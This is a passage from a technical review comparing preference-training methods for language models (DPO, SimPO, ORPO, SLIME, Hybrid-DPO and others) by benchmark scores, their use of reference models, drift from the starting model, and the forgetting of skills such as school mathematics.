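SquaredPO avoided DPO's deterioration, but it barely improved on the starting model. The probability of chosen responses still fell, though much less than with DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The researchers used standard DPO settings for both methods and did not tune SquaredPO, so it may be able to learn more than it did in this test.

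### Adding more terms

SLIME, which Afanasyev and Iov introduced in 2026, has no reference model and combines three terms. One is an SFT term on the chosen response. Another is a contrast between the two responses that stops once the chosen one leads by 1.5 nats per token. The third discourages very low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response:

average over tokens of [ softplus( −log π(token) − δ ) ]^p, where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

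With their settings of δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5, a token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.14 to this sum before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 21. The term is meant to keep the model from unlearning ordinary grammar and sound partial reasoning that appear in rejected responses. But this floor doesn't depend on the probability the starting model gave a token. If the starting model already gave a word in the rejected response a very low probability, the term pushes that probability up.

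Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, SLIME scored 5.49 to DPO's 4.92 with Llama 3.2, 5.93 to 5.30 with Qwen3, and 6.15 to 5.15 with Gemma 3. On Arena-Hard, DPO did better than SLIME with Llama 3.2. For Gemma 3, removing SLIME's SFT term lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.21, and removing its term for rejected tokens lowered the score to 5.74. Afanasyev and Iov attribute the gains to preserved likelihoods but don't report any likelihoods, and they used one setting of each method for all three models.

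Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third response to each pair. This is the reference model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The loss is

L = L_DPO + λ · max( 0, log π(y_l|x) − log π(y_w|x) ) · L_pen(y_g)

where y_g is the greedy answer and L_pen falls as that answer becomes less likely. The penalty applies only while the model still finds the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, and it grows with the size of the error. Training treats the middle factor as a fixed weight, so it does not itself push the two responses apart.

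The penalty could counteract the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves most of that probability to the most likely one. Sun did not test this, and instead justifies the method on the grounds that the greedy answer may be a habit that the preference pairs fail to correct. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4% with the penalty for Llama 3, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma 2. Sun ran no other benchmarks and says future work should check whether the penalty harms other skills.

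### Which remedies keep the model near its starting point?

A remedy can protect the chosen responses and still let the model drift. In their run of 100 passes, Cho and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the reference model for four of the losses. DPO moved far from the reference, and so did DPO with an SFT term, which pushed the probability of chosen responses towards one. DPO-Positive and BDPO stayed close. For the other remedies, the evidence is indirect or missing:

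| Remedy | Chosen responses | Closeness to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term | Keeps raising them | Large drift |
| DPO-Positive | Resists a fall below the reference | Stayed close |
| BDPO | Limits the fall | Stayed close |
| DPO-Shift | More likely than under DPO | No KL measurement |
| Filtering by CHES | Removes the pairs that lower them most | No KL measurement |
| SquaredPO | Reduces the fall | Smaller changes on chosen responses, other text unknown |
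| SLIME | Keeps raising them | No reference in the loss and no KL measurement |
| Sun's penalty | No direct protection | Pushes away from the reference model's likeliest answer |

Even DPO-Positive and BDPO use the reference model only for responses in the dataset. If a model trained with either of them began to favour an unseen response, the loss would not change unless the probabilities of the paired responses also changed. The direct way to catch this is to sample from the model during training, either to label new responses in each round or to add an explicit KL penalty, as HyPO does. Both bring back some of the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid.

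## Do methods without a reference model do as well as DPO?

SimPO provides the best-known evidence for dropping the reference model. In 2024, Meng and colleagues applied nine preference methods to four starting models and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2. Two of the models were Mistral and Llama 3 after SFT on UltraChat, and these learned from the published UltraFeedback pairs. The other two were the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Each of these wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called PairRM picked the best and the worst as the pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent:

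| Method | Reference model in the loss | Mistral, public data | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Llama 3, public data | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | Yes | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | Yes | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| SimPO | No | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| ORPO | No | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |

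SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. DPO beat ORPO in all four, narrowly on the first Mistral model and by almost 12 points on the instruction-tuned Llama 3. DPO also beat the three other methods in the comparison that lack a reference model, CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, in every setting. Lacking a reference model therefore doesn't predict where a method ranks.

Results were less consistent on Arena-Hard. SimPO beat DPO by 7.5 points on the Llama 3 model trained on public data but by only 1.2 on the instruction-tuned one, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, ORPO, CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF all beat DPO, although they had lost to it on AlpacaEval 2. CPO came first with 22.6%, compared with 21.0% for SimPO and 16.3% for DPO. Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's and that Arena-Hard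 doesn't penalize length.

### Better preference pairs

Two months after the first version of the paper, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, choosing the pairs:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 → 48.2 | 37.9 → 47.5 | 32.6 → 35.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 → 46.8 | 35.6 → 42.4 | 30.5 → 36.6 |
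| SimPO | 44.7 → 53.7 | 40.5 → 47.5 | 33.8 → 36.5 |
| ORPO | 28.5 → 38.1 | 27.4 → 33.8 | 25.8 → 28.2 |

The SimPO paper concludes that a strong starting model and good data make the differences between algorithms less pronounced. This holds for raw win rate, where SimPO and DPO are now equal, and for Arena-Hard, where IPO now matches SimPO. But SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate grew from 4.4 points to 5.5, because DPO's answers were about 13% longer. ORPO stayed about ten points behind DPO on the same measure. The more reliable result is that changing the reward model raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 9.0, more than either would gain from switching to the other's loss.

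The weakness of ORPO, CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF in chat comparisons may come more from their SFT term than from the missing reference model. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO, its length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, although the term helped on school mathematics. ORPO gained more than ten points in a later experiment that moved its SFT term to a separate stage.

Google's Gemma-2-9B-it gave similar results. DPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 67.8%, and SimPO raised it to between 71.0% and 72.4%, depending on the learning rate. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 58.9% and the three SimPO models scored between 58.3% and 59.1%. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by real users, the best SimPO model ranked 25th and the original model ranked 36th. This shows that the gains extended beyond automated judges, but it doesn't compare SimPO with DPO.

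### Taking out only the reference model

Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length and adds a target margin. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing only the reference model. They trained their Mistral model with DPO and with a loss that has neither a reference model nor length normalisation, and reported the best result for each over several values of β.

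They also tried a third loss, which keeps a reference of an unusual kind. It scores a response by how well one could guess the prompt from it. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of the response given the prompt, divided by the probability of the response on its own, times a factor for the prompt that cancels within a pair. The implicit reward is therefore

r(x,y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y) ]

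where π_SFT(y) is the probability that the SFT model gives the response without seeing the prompt. This is DPO with a reference model that can't read the question.

| Loss | Reference | AlpacaEval 2 score | Answer length, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 7.57 | 1.0 |
| DPO | SFT model, with the prompt | 16.25 | 1.8 |
| Prompt likelihood | SFT model, without the prompt | 13.63 | 1.9 |
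| Plain loss | None | 12.84 | 3.6 |

All three losses improved on the starting model, and DPO did best. Removing the reference model lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the answers. Meng and colleagues found nearly the same drop on their own Mistral model, where SimPO without length normalisation scored 3.2 points below DPO. Two separate groups thus found that dropping the reference model without replacing it makes this model worse.

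The reference model that isn't given the prompt recovered almost all of DPO's control over length but less than a quarter of the lost score. This fits the idea that a reference model works partly by cancelling whatever makes a text likely or unlikely regardless of the prompt, especially its length. Length normalisation does this without a second model. When both methods used length normalisation, DPO nearly matched SimPO on the Mistral model trained on public data but scored about ten points lower on the instruction-tuned one.

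Liu and colleagues found that the model gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities with the plain loss than with DPO, but that these probabilities differed less between chosen and rejected responses. The plain loss had made the model generally less likely to stop. They take DPO's more selective effect on the token as evidence that the reference model stabilises training.

The researchers also revisited the claim that ORPO beats DPO. On the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, ORPO scored 14.7 and Zephyr, a DPO model built on the same pretrained Mistral, scored 13.42. But Zephyr used β = 0.1. When the researchers trained their own DPO model with β = 0.01, it scored 16.25, higher than ORPO. However, they chose β by its score on this same benchmark, so their DPO result was the best of several runs, while ORPO's score came from a model that others had trained.

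### How much of the ranking comes from tuning?

A fair comparison needs each method at its best settings, and DPO's may lie outside the range researchers usually search. In their 2024 comparison, Meng and colleagues tuned all the baselines, but for DPO they tried only β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues later searched down to 0.001 on similar models and the same two datasets. DPO did best at β = 0.003 on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and at 0.005 on Mistral. The 2024 DPO scores may therefore be too low.

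Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods using the same two stages, SFT on UltraChat followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. They tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with several learning rates, and the project took about 651 GPU-days. They removed ORPO's SFT term from the second stage and gave its odds ratio a tunable β.

They expected the form of the comparison to matter as well as the score. Pairwise methods, which include DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Pointwise methods push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, each regardless of the other. These are the Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1:

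| | Reference model in the loss | No reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | DPO 19.0%, IPO 19.1% | SimPO 21.5%, ORPO 20.9% |
| Pointwise | APO-Zero 17.3%, Cal-DPO 15.2%, NCA 15.1% | ASFT 13.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend up to two points either way, so the four pairwise methods are hard to rank. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points here, compared with 7.5 on the earlier Llama 3 model trained on the same public data. The models and training runs differ, so we can't attribute the whole change to tuning. ORPO's score relative to DPO changed more, from five points lower on Arena-Hard in the 2024 comparison to slightly higher here.

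All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the difference between pairwise and pointwise methods had no effect on performance, a split this clean would happen by chance one time in 70. Removing the reference model had no consistent effect in the table. The pairwise methods without one did slightly better than those with one, but the only pointwise method without one did worst.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss keeps pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt together and uses capacity that harder pairs need. If so, pointwise losses should do worse only on tasks of medium difficulty, and their other results are consistent with this. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 91.2% of comparisons after DPO, 91.6% after SimPO and 90.2% after ORPO, and most of the pointwise methods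 were in the same range. On UltraFeedback, which is hard for this small model, the methods showed no clear separation. With Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, it again made no consistent difference whether the loss used a log-ratio to the reference model or an odds ratio.

DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did better than the other methods when SFT used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat. The researchers varied the amount of SFT before preference training from 1% of the dataset (about 2,000 conversations) to all of it, and every method reached at least 95% of its full score with roughly a tenth of the data. SimPO and ORPO score a response by its current probability, which probably reflects quality poorly in a model that has barely learned to follow instructions. DPO and IPO measure how much that probability has changed since preference training began, so the model's initial errors affect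 them less.

Most developers can't tune on this scale, so a method's sensitivity to its settings matters in itself. Fan and colleagues designed ξ-DPO to avoid the search over SimPO's β and γ. It has one setting, which they choose before training from a quantile of the distribution of reward gaps. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes AlphaDPO as another attempt at the same problem, with a parameter α that moves the loss from SimPO's towards DPO's.

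### Using a stronger reference model

The reference model in DPO need not be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger ones, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best score for each combination over the values of β they tried:

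| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The Mistral model gained four points with Mistral v0.2 as its reference, almost matching the reference's score. With the much stronger Llama 3 as its reference, it did slightly worse than with its own starting point. Tulu 2 improved a little with Llama 3 as its reference, but with Mistral v0.2 it fell below its starting score and its output became degenerate at β = 0.1 and below.

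The researchers conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is compatible with the model in training. The two Mistral models share a pretrained model, and Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2, the predecessor of Llama 3. Compatible models can use different tokenizers, as Llama 3 and Tulu 2 do, because DPO needs only the total log-probability each model assigns to a response. Four combinations are too few to establish the rule, and the researchers say they lack a good way to measure how similar two models are.

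The best value of β was 1 in both successful combinations, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference. The larger β probably makes DPO resemble imitation of the stronger model. At β = 1, a pair starts with a weight of almost one if the stronger model's log-probability margin for the chosen response over the rejected one is 20 nats larger than that of the model in training, and almost zero if it is 20 nats smaller. Training thus concentrates on the pairs where the stronger model has the larger margin, and stops once the trained model's margin has caught up. The gain therefore isn't evidence that holding a model near its own starting point is useful.

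Pre-DPO gets its reference from a first round of preference training on the same model, so the reference should be compatible with the model being trained. This may be why Pan and colleagues found modest gains in both model families they tested.

### Ignoring the reference model on some pairs

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that a better reference model still ranks many pairs wrongly. They computed log-probabilities for the UltraFeedback training pairs under three versions of Llama 3. Even the version trained with SimPO gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. The count uses total log-probabilities, which fall as a response gets longer, so some of these pairs may be included only because the chosen response is longer.

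On such pairs, DPO reduces its updates while the model still prefers the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, keeps the reference model's margin when it favours the chosen response and otherwise replaces it with zero:

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ] − max(0, γ_ref) )

The method is called HyPO for short, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name, which adds an explicit KL penalty.

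In the first of the two pairs used earlier to illustrate γ_ref (β = 0.1 for both), the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on this pair, and the weight falls to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Hybrid-DPO starts at 0.88 and is still at 0.5 by then. In the second pair, the reference model ranks the responses correctly, and the two methods are identical. A loss with no reference model would give this pair an initial weight of only 0.12.

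Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on the first Mistral model is a similar relative improvement, 42%. The result suggests that much of SimPO's gain comes from putting more weight on wrongly ordered pairs, and that a method can get this benefit while keeping the reference model for other pairs.

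Hybrid-DPO loses part of DPO's original guarantee, though. In DPO's derivation, γ_ref preserves the starting model's odds between responses of equal quality, whichever response the model favours. Hybrid-DPO sets negative values of γ_ref to zero, so it preserves those odds only when they agree with the label. According to Yuan and colleagues, RainbowPO (by Zhao, Winata and colleagues) instead mixes the usual reference model with an idealised one that has the same margin for every pair, so its margin falls between DPO's γ_ref and SimPO's constant γ.

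### Updating the reference during training

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), from another paper led by Gorbatovski, updates the reference model to follow the model being trained. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that relaxing the constraint improves performance, and Yuan and colleagues cite it as evidence that updating the reference reduces over-optimisation.

When the reference is replaced with the current model during training, it limits how far the model moves between updates but no longer limits the total distance. Suppose β is 0.1 and a pair's two log-ratios differ by 30 nats, which gives the pair a weight of 0.047 in the gradient. Replacing the reference returns both log-ratios to zero and the weight to 0.5. Training must then separate the log-ratios by another 30 nats to reach the same loss, for a total of 60 relative to the original model. The same is true of repeated rounds of DPO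 that each use the latest model as the new reference, such as the four rounds in the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues.

An updated reference therefore still constrains the model, but keeps it close to a recent version of itself. This may make training more stable without preserving any particular behaviour of the starting model. A better win rate under TR-DPO is consistent with the original reference limiting how much models improve, and also with models needing some reference at every step.

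### Training on the model's own outputs

All the comparisons so far use fixed pairs, which limit what the loss can reward. Çağatan and Akgün asked whether a method without a reference model also works when the model learns from its own samples. Since maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the objective behind the simplest form of SimPO, they compared RLHF with its usual KL penalty to a version that uses an entropy bonus instead.

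They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The algorithm was RLOO, which scores samples with a reward model, as PPO does, but doesn't need PPO's critic, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with those in the dataset. The two adjusted rewards were

- with a KL penalty: r(x,y) − β [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]
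- with an entropy bonus: r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

The second divides by length because a model could otherwise collect the bonus by writing longer summaries. The KL runs used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and a well-tuned penalty kept training stable. For the entropy bonus, the researchers tried six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, mostly at much lower learning rates:

| Model size | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
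|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Over-optimised | Stable, better than SFT | Not reported |
| 2.8 billion | Over-optimised | Over-optimised, no better than SFT | Over-optimised, no better than SFT |
| 6.9 billion | Over-optimised | Stable | Not reported |

The entropy bonus contributed little to the two stable cases. On the smallest model, a coefficient of zero worked about as well, so the low learning rate is what stabilised training. The bonus also shrank during stable runs and grew in runs that over-optimised. A rising bonus means that the model is generating text to which it assigns lower and lower probability, as one would expect when its output becomes odd.

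To check whether the entropy term itself was at fault, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for predictable text. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the entropy bonus had failed, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed at every coefficient tested.

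They also measured how far the model moved at each update. With a KL penalty, the divergence between successive versions stayed bounded. With an entropy bonus, it kept growing, even in runs that looked healthy at first. PPO's clipping range restricts how much one update can change the probability of a sample. When they reduced it from 0.2 to 0.0001 on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, training still drifted and over-optimised.

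The total KL divergence from the starting model was a poor predictor of collapse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model collapsed at divergences where the smallest and largest models did not. Developers who rely on a low learning rate therefore can't assume that a divergence safe for one model is safe for another.

Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed, and they acknowledge that chance could partly explain why the middle-sized model was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one. They used a single task, having dropped a second dataset because they couldn't reproduce its DPO baselines. The two regularisers also differed in strength. For a 50-token summary, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 points per nat, whereas the entropy bonus adds only 0.01 even at its largest coefficient. A stronger entropy bonus seems unlikely to have helped, since having none did as well,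 but the experiment doesn't compare the two regularisers at equal strength.

### Why SimPO works on fixed pairs

If the entropy bonus is unreliable, SimPO's success needs another explanation. Çağatan and Akgün don't think a low learning rate fully explains it, because one of the SimPO runs on Llama 3 used a higher rate than DPO. They point to the fixed pairs, which keep the training on ordinary text, and to the constant margin γ, which replaces the reference model's margin.

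They consider fixed pairs only a partial safeguard, since DPO can over-optimise within a single pass through such data. The margin isn't essential either, because SimPO with γ = 0 still scored higher than DPO on both Mistral models. They explain stability as the combined effect of the learning rate, the margin and the model's capacity. Large models trained on varied chat data can learn useful distinctions between responses, while a small model on an easy task runs out of distinctions to learn and starts to lower the loss without improving its responses. They conclude that reference models are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent over-optimisation on fixed pairs.

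The losses suggest a simpler reason. With an explicit entropy bonus and a coefficient of 0.5, a model gains half a point of reward whenever the log-probability of its summaries falls by one nat per token. In SimPO, if the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by one nat per token, the changes cancel and the loss stays the same. The derivation links SimPO to an entropy bonus, but training never adds that bonus to the reward, so a model can't gain it by writing strange text.

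## How much of the starting model survives without a reference?

A model can win more chat comparisons and still get worse at tasks that the preference data don't cover. If DPO's reference terms protect the starting model's skills, SimPO models should lose more of those skills than DPO models do. Meng and colleagues ran the models from their chat comparison on six standard tests, so we can check this directly.

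### Mathematics, knowledge and common sense

The largest losses were in school mathematics. These are the GSM8K scores in percent, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| Method | Mistral, public data | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Llama 3, public data | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
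| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

SimPO lost about twice as much as DPO on the Llama 3 model trained on public data. It also lost five points on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where DPO lost almost nothing. On the other two models, DPO lost slightly more than SimPO. DPO's largest drop was almost 19 points, on the instruction-tuned Llama 3, so including the reference model in the loss function did not prevent serious damage.

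Scores on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, barely changed. Across the four models, no DPO, SimPO or ORPO run lost more than 1.7 points. Scores on ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) generally rose. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because UltraFeedback contains prompts similar to those tests.

The SimPO paper suggests that the loss in mathematics may come from the training data, the training settings or a mismatch between the prompt formats used in training and testing. Another possible cause it gives is likelihood displacement, a particular risk in mathematics because the right and wrong answers in a pair may differ by a single token.

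The choice of preference data affects which skills a model keeps. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Jia and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics, first with SFT and then on preference pairs. GSM8K accuracy rose from 75.1% after SFT to 77.3% with DPO and 77.5% with SimPO. On ARC, which the pairs did not cover, DPO lost 1.7 points and SimPO lost 2.7.

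### The reference model or the SFT term?

Meng and colleagues think models trained with ORPO kept their mathematical ability largely because of ORPO's SFT term. The table below, drawn from their full results, gives each method's average change in GSM8K score across the four models, in percentage points. It includes two further methods that use a reference model: KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad one at a time, and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO.

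| Method | Reference model | SFT term | Average change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | No | Yes | +2.5 | −4.1 |
| SLiC-HF | No | Yes | +1.3 | −2.1 |
| CPO | No | Yes | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| KTO | Yes | No | −2.6 | −11.7 |
| RRHF | No | Yes | −7.7 | −23.4 |
| DPO | Yes | No | −8.3 | −18.9 |
| IPO | Yes | No | −9.0 | −23.7 |
| SimPO | No | No | −11.0 | −18.0 |
| R-DPO | Yes | No | −11.3 | −24.8 |

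The three methods that did best have an SFT term and no reference model. Among the methods without an SFT term, SimPO, which has no reference model, had a result within the range of those that use one. On this test, the SFT term made more difference than the reference model.

An SFT term doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its starting performance, though. RRHF includes one, yet the Mistral model trained on public data fell from 28.1% to 4.8% after RRHF training. The other three models each lost less than three points. RRHF's ranking loss may have outweighed its SFT term, a known risk with this method, but Meng and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

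The SFT term might also seem protective because models trained with it change less, but this can't be the whole explanation. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, ORPO gained only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with DPO's 14.3, so there was less change to do harm. On the first Mistral model, however, the two methods gained about the same on AlpacaEval 2, yet ORPO gained 14 points on GSM8K while DPO lost six. Retention can't explain a gain of that size, so ORPO must have taught the model something or brought out an ability that the earlier SFT had left unused.

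### The learning rate

After Meng and colleagues released their best Llama 3 model, users reported that it had become worse at GSM8K and MMLU. The researchers then trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with SimPO at three learning rates. They used versions of GSM8K and MMLU that give no worked examples, so the scores differ from those above:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
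| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 18.6 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 1.5. Doubling the learning rate raised AlpacaEval 2 by another 9.1 points and lowered GSM8K by another 19.6. Every run used the same loss function, which has no reference model, so the lack of one doesn't by itself cause forgetting. The experiment had no DPO runs, so it's unclear whether reference terms would have helped at the higher rate.

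On MMLU with five examples, the same released model scored 66.5%, compared with 67.1% before training. Without examples, its score fell by almost seven points. This suggests that the model kept much of its knowledge but became worse at using it without examples. Its GSM8K score fell sharply both with and without examples.

Adding an SFT term to SimPO also reduced the loss in mathematics. With the pairs chosen by the stronger reward model, it raised the five-example GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering almost two thirds of the loss. Halving the learning rate led to almost no loss in mathematics and a higher AlpacaEval 2 score, 44.6% compared with 41.4% with the SFT term. The comparison is rough because the GSM8K results come from different versions of the test, and Meng and colleagues report only one result with the SFT term.

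The starting model also matters. On Gemma-2-9B-it, Meng and colleagues found almost no loss at any learning rate. The GSM8K score started at 87.4% and ended at 88.5% with DPO and between 87.4% and 88.3% with SimPO. MMLU fell from 72.7% to 72.2% with DPO, and to 71.5% in the worst SimPO run. That run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which had lowered Llama 3's GSM8K score by more than 20 points. The researchers suspect an underlying difference between the two models but don't identify it.

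### A case where SimPO lost much more

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues is the strongest evidence against SimPO. They first trained Llama 3 on eight sets of commonsense questions, then gave it general SFT and preference training on UltraFeedback. This tests whether a skill from an earlier stage of fine-tuning survives:

| Training | Reference model | AlpacaEval 2 | BoolQ | HellaSwag | Average of eight tests |
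|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions only | | 3.4 | 74.2 | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| Then IPO | Yes | 7.6 | 74.9 | 94.3 | 85.1 |
| Then DPO | Yes | 11.6 | 73.0 | 93.9 | 83.8 |
| Then KTO | Yes | 8.0 | 44.5 | 93.4 | 76.2 |
| Then SimPO | No | 12.7 | 33.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| Then R-DPO | Yes | 11.4 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

SimPO lost 14.5 points on average, while DPO lost 1.2 and did almost as well on AlpacaEval 2. But R-DPO has the same reference terms as DPO and lost as much as SimPO, so the missing reference model can't be the only explanation.

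Some of the scores also look more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of knowledge. BoolQ questions are yes/no, so guessing should give about 50%. A model that scores 25% or 34% is probably no longer answering in the form the test requires. BoolQ and HellaSwag account for about 60% of SimPO's total loss. SimPO lost between six and ten points on the other six tests, still much more than DPO.

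Yang and colleagues attribute forgetting to changes in the angles between neurons' weight vectors. They think these angles store some of a model's knowledge. In the layers they examined, DPO made the vectors bunch together, and lowering β strengthened the effect. Their method, RoPO, keeps the DPO loss but mainly rotates the weights together, which preserves the angles. It scored 85.4% on the commonsense tests and 13.7% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, scored 85.0% and 9.4%. Restricting the parameters can therefore also help preserve the starting model, although the LoRA model also learned less.

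### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

All these anchors limit how far a model moves, so we would expect that distance to predict how much it forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, using only prompts from the new task. The RLHF penalty uses the opposite direction.

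They began with a small network that they could train to convergence and that had already learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but plotting forgetting against the KL divergence put the results of both methods on a single curve, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would mean that the divergence predicted forgetting perfectly.

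The divergence in the usual direction did nearly as well, at 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so the advantage didn't come from reinforcement learning itself.

The relationship was weaker in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, where R² was 0.71. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the same KL divergence and forgetting, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. One Llama model showed no forgetting after learning an arithmetic game, despite a divergence of 71 nats, while a Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks at a divergence of only 3 nats.

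A low divergence on the training prompts is therefore encouraging, but the skills themselves still need to be tested. For example, Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence for SimPO on UltraFeedback responses, but this is weak evidence of how well the model can still do school mathematics.

### Where the training responses come from

Both groups trace the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on one task and measured the average loss on five others. SFT used correct answers from a larger Llama model. The reinforcement-learning algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that are better than the group's average. The table shows the loss in percentage points, with negative numbers for gains:

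| New task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic game (Countdown) | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, but the penalty doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the models learned and forgot about as much as before, except for Llama on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their models also kept their earlier skills.

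This seems to conflict with the over-optimisation that Çağatan and Akgün saw when they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The difference may come from the reward, since their reward model could give bad summaries high scores, whereas the forgetting experiments rewarded answers that a program could check. The good retention in those experiments therefore doesn't show that a penalty is unnecessary when the reward is unreliable.

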